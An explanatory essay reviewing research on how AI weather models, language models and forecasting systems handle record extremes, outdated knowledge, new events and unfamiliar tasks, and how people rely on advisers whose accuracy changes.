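### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real record-breaking weather. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

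Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Fuxi, with ECMWF's leading physics-based model, HRES. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES for most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But on the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model for almost all forecast lengths. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

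The AI models' errors on records were mostly in one direction:

| Type of record | AI forecasts | HRES forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Too cool, increasingly so for larger records | Slightly too cool for larger records |
| Cold | Too warm, increasingly so for larger records | About the same error for all records |
| Wind | Too weak, increasingly so for larger records | Slightly too weak for larger records |

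The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. With a hard cap at an old record of 38°C, the forecast would be 1°C too low on a 39°C day and 5°C too low on a 43°C day. A 2021 heatwave in North America broke local records by up to 5°C, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026).

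Testing only on record-breaking days could unfairly favour a model that predicts too many records, because false alarms wouldn't count against it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate.

The weather researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon that the tested AI models belong to an older generation and each give a single forecast. Newer "probabilistic" models forecast many possible outcomes, and their developers claim that they capture extremes better. Zhang and colleagues did not test these newer models but expect them to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same historical data.

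### Better on ordinary days, worse in an emergency

These results are compatible because records are rare. With two forecast times a day in 2020, the 244,450 cells produce about 179 million temperature readings, of which roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. In an invented example, an AI model has a smaller typical error than a physics-based one on ordinary days but a larger one on records, which make up one case in 1,000:

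| Typical error (root mean square) | Ordinary cases | Records | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 1.80°C | 5.00°C | 1.81°C |
| Physics-based model | 2.00°C | 3.00°C | 2.00°C |

The AI model's large errors on record temperatures raise its overall error by only 0.01°C. A weather service that chose between the models by overall error would pick the AI model and get worse forecasts of record heat.

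Many AI weather models are trained to minimize their average squared error. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this weakens the extremes in their forecasts. If a storm has an even chance of bringing winds of 10 or 30 metres a second to a town, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20, which is wrong either way. Probabilistic models avoid this problem by giving both possibilities, but a model trained only on winds up to 30 may still leave out the possibility of 40.

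A physics-based model can work further outside past conditions because its equations are something like the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem. But those equations are only approximate, so AI could do better in familiar conditions.

A forecast error matters to someone deciding whether to evacuate if it changes the decision. Suppose a family's house can withstand a Category 3 hurricane but not a Category 5, and being caught in the stronger storm would be a hundred times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. The family should leave if the chance of a Category 5 is above 1%. Forecasters often estimate such chances by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. For Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts with the version trained without strong storms, and none came close to Category 5. A family relying on those forecasts would have thought the risk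 was practically zero and stayed.

The family might still be better off with this forecast than with none, since they would at least know that a dangerous storm was coming and roughly where. But without the AI model, people would normally have a physics-based forecast, so it is fairer to compare the AI forecast with that. Neither study observed what people did with the forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a weather service could correct the bias by treating an AI forecast slightly below the old record as a warning. They shifted all the forecasts up or down by varying amounts and found that even when an AI model caught the same share of real records as HRES, it gave more false alarms. Consulting several AI models would not help much either, because they tended to make errors on the same events.

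Zhang and colleagues recommend running both AI and physics-based models. Forecasters could use AI for ordinary weather and give more weight to the physics-based model when either one predicts values close to a local record. The results support this rule, but nobody has yet shown how well it would work in practice. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, told Tandon that the findings are a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly, since people most need accurate forecasts just before extreme weather.

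### Training on simulated extremes and climates

Developers can give more weight to the rare extremes in their data, but Sun and colleagues point out that this can't help with events missing from the data. They also doubt that generative AI could supply the missing storms, because nobody has shown that it can produce realistic extremes beyond those in its own training data. They think it is more promising to simulate stronger storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. Weather centres could find such storms efficiently by starting more simulations from the ones that already seem to be heading towards an extreme.

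Making AI models obey physical laws may help less than expected. In a real cyclone, the pressure pulling air inwards roughly balances the effects of rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the centres of storms, even in the version that was trained on strong cyclones and forecast them fairly well. Sun and colleagues therefore think the version trained without strong cyclones failed mainly because it lacked those examples.

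Another remedy is to correct the forecast afterwards. Beucler and colleagues give the example of Typhoon Saola in 2023. AI models predicted its path fairly well for the first few days but had difficulty predicting its strength. A second, smaller model, trained to estimate a cyclone's strength from the surrounding weather in the forecast, recovered much of the missing accuracy. This works if the large model predicts the surrounding weather correctly and the small one was trained on comparable storms.

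For long-term climate change, developers can train AI on simulations of possible futures. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AI models that imitate physics-based climate models. They trained the AI models on simulations of the past and of several emission scenarios up to 2100, then tested them on a scenario left out of training. The table shows how much the temperature error differed from the error in a standard test on a moderate scenario. Each range covers five physics-based models that the AI models imitated.

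| Scenario left out | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | +45% to +67% | −4% to +2% | +30% to +135% |
| High emissions | −25% to −11% | −1% to +1% | −1% to +15% |
| Very high emissions | +28% to +69% | −4% to +2% | −1% to +37% |

Two of the three models did much worse on the lowest and highest scenarios than on the one in between. This suggests that simulated futures help most when they range from below to above what actually happens. ConvLSTM's error barely changed in any scenario, so models don't always fail outside their training range. The percentages call for some caution because they compare errors on different scenarios, some of which may be easier to predict. Differences in difficulty may also explain why most errors fell when Navarro and colleagues trained the models on simulations up to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2023.

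Success in such a test shows only that the AI can imitate a physics-based model, as Beucler and colleagues emphasize. Physics-based models disagree about how much the world will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide, and observations can't yet settle the matter. Greenhouse gases and air pollution changed together in the past, so a model trained only on observations may not be able to separate their effects. Beucler and colleagues therefore want AI climate models to treat each cause of warming as an input that researchers can vary independently. In simulations, researchers can raise one cause while holding the others fixed, which supplies the varied data that premise 3 requires.

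In early comparisons, several AI climate models given historical sea temperatures reproduced the main features of the atmosphere since 1979, though some underestimated the warming trend. When researchers made the sea uniformly warmer than in the training data, the models' responses differed from one another. At least some of the responses must therefore have been wrong, even though the models had reproduced the past reasonably well.

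Combining AI with physics is another option. Some hybrid models keep the equations for large-scale air movements and learn only the processes that the equations represent poorly, such as those in clouds. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the AI's need to extrapolate. Navarro and colleagues note that NeuralGCM, a leading hybrid model, also has difficulty with extreme warming.

Even if AI became better at extremes, weather services could not easily abandon physics-based models. Beucler and colleagues point out that most AI weather models depend on physics-based ones for their training data and for the estimate of current weather that each forecast starts from. If services stopped maintaining the physics-based models because AI was more accurate on average, the data for the next generation of AI could get worse. The AI models are like the copiers in Rogers' model, whose success depends on others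 continuing to learn directly from the environment.

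## Language models tested on new events and unfamiliar tasks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text, whereas an AI weather model can only turn one state of the atmosphere into the next. The language model is a frozen adviser in that its developer trains it on text collected up to a certain date, called its *knowledge cut-off*, and its parameters then stay fixed until a new version comes out. But it can also search the web, read a document published this morning and work out what follows from it, without any change to its parameters. This makes it a self-updating adviser, provided that it finds the right document and uses it correctly.

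### Superseded medical advice

Clinical guidelines are useful for testing whether a model's knowledge is out of date, because medical societies publish dated versions that show what changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, turned 721 such changes into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, picked the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, picked the current one 55% of the time and the outdated one 25% of the time.

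Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the training cut-off. They suggest this is because few documents mention a guideline when it is new, whereas other texts have cited an older one for years. A model can therefore be out of date about changes made well before its cut-off, and a user who checks only that date will overestimate how current the model is.

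In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions, taken from systematic reviews, on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight relied on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this could harm a cancer patient, who might have a chest operation that no longer has any expected benefit, or wait longer for the right treatment. The model may also support its outdated advice with evidence that was valid under earlier standards, which makes the mistake harder for a doctor to notice.

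A model that has learned the current recommendation may not know when it was adopted. Guan and colleagues asked models whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew when a guideline was revised would change its answer in that year. GPT-5 did this for fewer than 4% of the revisions, and its answers followed no coherent pattern for 78%.

A language model also has no clock, so unless the software around it supplies today's date, any date it gives is a guess based on its training text. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an early session with Google's Gemini 3 in which the model's replies kept giving the year as 2024 and called the news articles he showed it fake. He had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool, and after he turned it on, the replies agreed with the actual date.

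### How far retrieval helps

Search tools do not always work so well. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two existing sets of tools for searching the medical literature. In this comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, higher than in the main test. One set raised its score to 85.3% and the other lowered it to 76.6%. Neither set changed the older GPT-4.1's score by much more than a percentage point. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline but also web pages that conflicted with it, and answered wrongly.

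In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations. For each one, they gave the model the old recommendation and the relevant passages of the new guideline, and asked it to write the updated recommendation. The models therefore did not have to find the evidence themselves. The table shows three of the 14 models.

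| Model | Answer reflects the change | Clinically correct | Includes every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model and the strongest of the 14 models tested, almost always detected that the advice had changed. It still gave a clinically wrong recommendation in about 8% of cases, even though its input contained the correct evidence. Leaving out part of a revision is often harmless, but two surgeons who reviewed 300 answers judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

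Outright repetition of old advice was less common. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The share was 3% when the new guideline only added a recommendation, but between 9% and 11% when it changed the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covered. Part of the old advice still holds in those revisions, and the model must identify which part. Explicitly instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall share to 4.3% but hardly changed the number of complete answers.

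Every question in this test included the old recommendation, so the results don't show whether the model was repeating advice it remembered or advice it had just read. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and graded the answers, although its grades matched the surgeons' between 85% and 99% of the time, depending on the question. No doctors answered the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol with the new guideline in its input would probably do better than a doctor who hasn't seen the guideline, but a doctor who has read it carefully might do better without the model, especially if the model leaves out a condition that decides whether the patient qualifies.

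Software changes in a similar way. Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and maintainers rename, replace or remove functions from one version to the next. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models kept recommending outdated functions when newer versions offered safer ones, mainly because of the age of their training data. In one of these studies, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved only 39.9% of 116 problems that each required a particular library version, even with ten attempts per problem.

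Developers can test a program immediately by running it, which isn't possible with medical advice. Collins and colleagues' simulated AI similarly learned directly from its environment, which let it overcome the limits of copying. However, running a program doesn't catch outdated functions that still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore counted all working programs separately from those that worked using only current functions. When models received the documentation for the right version, they improved moderately, and the two counts differed by only 3.7 percentage points.

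The newest documentation can also be wrong for a company that still runs a library version from several years ago. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's code works on a specified version, old or new. Search doesn't guarantee success either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed to solve a problem even though it could look up the correct function online.

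### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are a harder test than revised guidelines, which somebody has already written down, because the answers don't exist when the model makes its forecast.

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early scores from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions on which language models compete with people. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best models of 2024 scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets.

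The gap then narrowed quickly. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that superforecasters were well ahead of the best earlier AI on three sets of ForecastBench questions, with scores of 0.074 against 0.107, 0.111 against 0.133 and 0.115 against 0.145 (lower is better). The paper's new system got results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though the paper noted that ForecastBench is relatively easy. In February 2026, the forecasting tournament platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI could overtake its broader community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

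In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Parity here means that chance could explain the remaining difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally good. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the construction of data centres.

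Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the competing AI company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. It adds that top human forecasters use AI for research, so their scores don't measure unaided human forecasting. If anything, this makes the AI results more impressive, because the systems matched people who had some AI help.

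These systems are usually ordinary language models inside a program that makes them search for information, divide a question into parts and compare the answers. Their developers can also test them on old questions, using only the information available at the time, to find out which instructions would have produced better forecasts. A model with fixed parameters can evidently keep up with ordinary political and economic events over a few months if it can read the news.

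### Abrupt breaks and new topics

A good average score doesn't show whether an AI can foresee an abrupt break, because rare events barely affect the average. Suppose that three in every 1,000 questions concern upheavals that happen. A forecaster who gave each of them a 1% chance would score only 0.002 worse overall than an otherwise identical forecaster who gave each 50%. The difference between superforecasters and the public in the early ForecastBench results was more than ten times as large.

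AI forecasters may have difficulty when conditions change. Telling the Future attributes much of AI's advantage to how quickly it can base each part of a forecast on historical frequencies. That helps when history is a good guide, but Hendry's location shifts make historical frequencies misleading. Human forecasters rely on these frequencies too, so a break could hurt both. The published contest averages don't separate surprising breaks from ordinary questions, so they don't show whether AI or human forecasters lose more accuracy when a break occurs.

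Someone choosing between two options needs to know what would happen under each, so the closest evidence comes from conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed thought that AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may be inadequate for choosing a policy, because a policy and an outcome can be correlated without one causing the other.

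When the topic changes, a person also has to decide how much weight to give the AI's forecast. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when people who don't know how good an AI's forecasts are can still be certain of doing better with them than without. In their basic model, this requires

γ < δv

δ is the weakest link between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, measured as a covariance. γ is the strongest link they consider possible between the AI's errors and their own. v is the share of the variation in their own forecasts that is noise. If the AI tends to be wrong in the opposite direction from the person, any dependable link with the truth is enough. If the two tend to be wrong together, the AI has to be well informed or the person badly informed. With δ at 0.4, for example, someone whose forecasts are half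 noise needs γ to be below 0.2, while someone whose forecasts are only a tenth noise needs it to be below 0.04.

On ForecastBench, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of GPT-5 and of human experts had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. This is weak evidence that AI and people reason alike, because yes-or-no questions produce high correlations almost automatically. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. If half the events happen and two forecasters always answer 50%, apart from independent random noise of about 10 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though neither has any information about the events. Another reason for doubt is that the human forecasts in these data have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of answering 50% every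 time, which is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' scores on the same benchmark.

Byun and Wilder's test of new topics is more informative. They fitted a rule for combining human and AI forecasts on all topics but one, then compared it on the omitted topic with a rule fitted on that topic. On ForecastBench, the transferred rule did somewhat worse on two topics and better on two others, perhaps because it had more data. They repeated the test on predictions of social science experiments, using the smaller GPT-5-mini. The transferred rule did worse on seven of ten topics, and its error was more than six times as large on two of them, immigration attitudes and race and ethnicity.

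The test evaluates a combination of two forecasts, so it doesn't show how well the AI does alone on an unfamiliar topic. But someone who has learned how far to trust an AI on one subject can't assume the same degree of trust is right for another. Byun and Wilder found no reliable way to predict where the rule would fail.

### Learning an unfamiliar game by acting

Unlike forecasting, ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires an AI to learn by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 turn-based game environments that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no prior knowledge solved every environment.

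The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with a person, specifically the second-best of ten first-time players. For each level, it is

(human moves / AI moves)²

and it can't exceed 1. An AI that needs ten times as many moves as the person gets 1% rather than 10%, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
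| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the foundation's rescoring in April. The last comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. An AI that solved every level but used 26% more moves than the person would score about 62.7%, so Astra didn't necessarily fail more than a third of the games. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave 62.7% as the Standard result. It also reported 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

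Memory affects the score because a model's parameters don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to stay in the text it carries from one move to the next. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large improvement from keeping that reasoning and summarizing older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score as 38.3%. The Standard harness that Astra used lets a model keep whatever notes it selects.

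Some of the progress may also reflect practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, which would have made the test less unfamiliar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

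Even so, these results add to the evidence from bandit strategies that a machine doesn't have to experiment at random. A random search would score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so the best models evidently choose informative moves and draw conclusions from them.

Keeping up with a changing world is harder than learning a new game. The rules of these games stay the same, so a model's notes become more complete as it plays, but in a changing world some notes become false and the model has to work out which ones. It is also clear from the start that a game is new and worth exploring, while a route adviser gets no such signal when a familiar road becomes slow. The games also show the result of each move at once, and a bad move harms no one. A closer test would change a game's rules halfway through without warning and count how many moves the model took to stop relying on its old notes.

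### Whether machines can conceive of something new

Forecasting questions and puzzle games present possibilities that somebody else has thought of. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people and AI differ most in conceiving of new possibilities. They say AI is largely backward-looking and imitative because it derives probabilities from past data, whereas people can reason forward from a theory about causes. People then run the experiments the theory suggests, which produce new data.

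Their main example is the aeroplane. Around 1900, a long record of failures and the opinion of several eminent scientists suggested that a heavier-than-air machine would not carry a person any time soon, if ever. The Wright brothers went ahead because they had a theory of what flight required, which divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering so that they could work on each separately. They argue that an AI trained on everything written by 1900 would have repeated the experts' pessimism. This claim goes further than the example of the early steam engine, where an adviser wrongly rejected a machine that already existed, because it implies that the adviser could not have proposed the aeroplane at all.

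AI solutions to open mathematical problems, if correct, provide some evidence that language models can do more than repeat their training data, because a proof that nobody has found can't be in that data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. It holds that if removing any single line never cuts a connected part of the network in two, then some collection of closed loops together passes along every line exactly twice. Telling the Future cites AI solutions to important open problems as a reason for abandoning its earlier doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge.

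But a theorem proved in 1900 is still true, so old records remain a sound basis for new work in mathematics. Mathematicians can also check a proposed proof without building anything, whereas the Wrights had to test wings in a wind tunnel after their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures. And people had already decided that the conjecture was worth solving. Success in mathematics therefore shows that AI can find a new answer to an established question under fixed rules, but it is weaker evidence that AI would pursue an unpopular idea about the physical world.

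A forecast about a new project comes closer to Felin and Holweg's concern. Some philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It answered 7%, partly because attempts at a vaccine had failed for 50 years, the kind of record that would have counted against the Wrights. But it also gave causal reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the length of clinical trials and people's reluctance to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

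A project with a 7% chance of success can still be worth funding. If a funder values halving the number of colds at 50 times the project's budget, the expected benefit is 3.5 times the budget. But an adviser that ranked projects only by their chance of success would put this one near the bottom.

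## Experiments with people as conditions change

An outdated adviser does harm only if its users would have chosen better alone. That depends on how quickly people notice a change, and on whether they trust their own observations when an adviser disagrees. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people notice change, mostly with simple games of chance.

### Noticing change without an adviser

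In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked 40 people at the University of Chicago to watch a computer draw coloured balls from one of two bins. The first bin held mostly red balls and the second held mostly blue ones. The computer started with the first bin, but before each draw it might switch permanently to the second. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so they had enough information to calculate the correct probability.

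For example, suppose 75% of the balls in each bin are its main colour and there is a 5% chance of a switch before each draw. A blue ball is three times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the red one, so drawing one triples the odds that the computer has switched. The probability of a switch is then 14% after one blue ball, 40% after a second and 69% after a third. Someone who says 69% after the first ball is overreacting, and someone who still says 14% after the third is underreacting.

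Each participant judged 18 sequences of ten balls. In each bin, 60%, 75% or 90% of the balls were the main colour, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. After a blue ball, participants typically raised their estimate by 8 percentage points when they should have raised it by 16. The shortfall was largest where switches were common and the colours most informative, with participants raising their estimate by 12 points instead of 23. Where switches were rare and the colours least informative, they raised it by 2 points instead of 6.

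Massey and Wu describe the pattern as underreaction in unstable settings with clear signals and overreaction in stable settings with noisy ones. They mean this as a relative claim, since people underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations. Their explanation is that people concentrate on the latest ball and neglect the process that produced it. The model they fitted to the answers makes it possible to work out what chance of a switch people seemed to assume:

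| True chance of a switch before each draw | Chance that fits people's answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10% |

The true chance of a switch varied tenfold across the settings, but the chance that fits people's answers varied only threefold. In the stable settings, people answered as if switches were more common than they really were, and in the unstable ones as if they were less common. Practice helped over the first few sequences but hardly at all afterwards.

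Behrens and colleagues (2007) found that people learn faster when outcomes are volatile, so each new result changes their expectations more. A driver who expects a 20-minute trip and takes 30 minutes might expect 21 minutes next time if traffic has been steady for years, but 24 if it keeps changing. Massey and Wu also found that people adjust to instability in the right direction, but that they adjust too little, at least when they learn about the instability from a stated percentage.

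Massey and Wu also mention companies that made each mistake, though they advise caution in interpreting such cases. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. A decade later, Xerox shifted significant resources to an X-ray method of making computer chips because Japanese manufacturers were doing so, but the industry did not follow.

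People choosing without advice therefore set a moderately good standard. A frozen adviser that always assumed the red bin would have ended up wrong in 12 of the 15 sequences where a switch was most likely, whereas people at least moved towards the right answer. But a program that applied the rules of probability would have earned an average of $14.23 for its estimates, compared with the participants' $11.62. That program would need the frequency of switches, which is usually unknown outside a laboratory.

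### When the adviser suddenly gets worse

People who use an adviser have to notice when its advice gets worse as well as when the world changes. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, chose their final move, and learned whether it was advantageous. The AI suggested either the best move available or the seventh best, which was always bad. After the first 20 puzzles, the share of good suggestions changed, and nobody told the participants. It fell from 80% to 20% for half of them and rose from 20% to 80% for the other half.

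Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the results for the group whose adviser got worse:

| Puzzles | Planned share of good suggestions | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | about 51% |
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Liu does not report the figure for the first ten puzzles, but it can be calculated from the other results. It suggests that participants learned to rely on the adviser while its advice was good. Just after the change, they did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. In the last five puzzles, they made up about a quarter of the loss.

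Liu counts a participant as recovered if they returned to 90% of their earlier score, and only about 8% did. This target is demanding because once the suggestions are mostly bad, a participant who recognizes this and ignores them all has to rely on their own chess skill, which may never have been good enough to reach the earlier score.

The participants' own chess doesn't seem to have got worse, because their first moves, chosen before they saw the suggestion, showed no comparable fall. Liu does not report how good those first moves were on average, so it is unclear whether people would have done better alone. Participants made good final moves in about 49% of puzzles over the whole experiment, but in only about 27% after the change. If they would have found good moves alone in fewer than 27% of puzzles, the adviser still helped them after the change. If the figure is between 27% and 49%,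 the adviser hurt them after the change but helped overall. If it is above 49%, they would have done better over the whole experiment without the adviser.

Participants got about 51% of the first ten puzzles right with mostly good suggestions, so they would probably have got fewer right alone. If so, the adviser is unlikely to have hurt them much over all 30 puzzles, though it could have if the bad phase had lasted longer.

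The feedback may have made the change harder to understand, because participants learned only whether their final move was good. Someone who gave up a good first move for a bad suggestion learned that the final move was bad, but not that the first had been good. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary by the laboratory behind the experiment, poor AI performance reduced participants' self-confidence, which drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. A bad adviser can therefore make people doubt their own judgment when they need to rely on it.

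The laboratory also studied people designing trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. Participants' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. Their self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy changed, whether it improved or worsened.

The chess experiment changed the adviser but not the environment. The best move in a chess position stays the same from year to year, so participants' own skill was as useful after the change as before. When the environment changes, people's knowledge may go out of date along with the adviser's training, in which case ignoring the advice helps less.

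### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

A worsening adviser would do no harm if people could always tell good advice from bad. Liu also reanalysed two studies in which the AI was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. In one, 244 people answered questions about art, and in the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Everyone answered before and after seeing the advice, so the first answer shows what they would have chosen alone.

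| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after correct advice | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology participants resisted wrong advice better, but they missed nine out of ten chances to correct their own mistakes. The two groups differed in many ways, so this comparison can't show that expertise was the reason. But the art study showed a similar pattern among its own participants. Those who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice. The correlation was −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was weaker in the dermatology study.

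These habits determine how far people's scores fall when an adviser gets worse. The next table shows how many percentage points the advice adds to or subtracts from the score of someone who keeps the same habits as the adviser's accuracy falls. It assumes that this person, working alone, would be right half the time, both on questions the adviser gets right and on those it gets wrong.

| Adviser correct | With the art group's habits | With the dermatology group's habits |
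|---|---|---|
| 80% | +9 | +3 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −10 | −5 |

The more receptive person gains more from a good adviser and loses more from a bad one. Which habit is better depends on how long the adviser stays good. If the adviser is right 80% of the time for nine years and 20% of the time for one, the receptive person comes out well ahead. Ideally, a person would correct many mistakes and keep most correct answers, but that requires some idea of which advice is wrong.

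Training people to judge themselves better did not produce this combination. In a study of 249 people solving logic problems, a tutorial reduced the average error in self-estimates from 1.67 to 1.14 among participants who had misjudged their own performance. But when the AI was wrong, Liu found that the tutorial made no detectable difference to participants' final answers.

Wrong advice does not always do much harm. When 258 people planned trips with an AI, 47% of their first answers and 46% of their final answers were correct in the cases where the AI was wrong. Scores after advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but most of that difference was already present in the first answers. If only the final answers had been recorded, the low scores in some versions could have been wrongly blamed on the AI.

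### Relying on a model in unfamiliar cases

A change in inputs can also make advice worse, as when a model trained on one group of people is used to judge another. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) tested whether people recognize this and rely on the model less. People relied on it more in the unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this result surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

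Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got mixed results in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. In two tasks, which used different sets of records, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the law again. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They saw a model's prediction for each case. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others didn't. For instance, if a model was trained only on older defendants, younger ones would differ from its training data.

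In both crime-prediction tasks, participants agreed with the model less often in unfamiliar cases and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions there. But in the profession task, they agreed with it more often in unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have stronger intuitions about professions. Those intuitions seem to have led participants to overrule the model in familiar cases, where it was accurate, so they did worse than the model in those cases.

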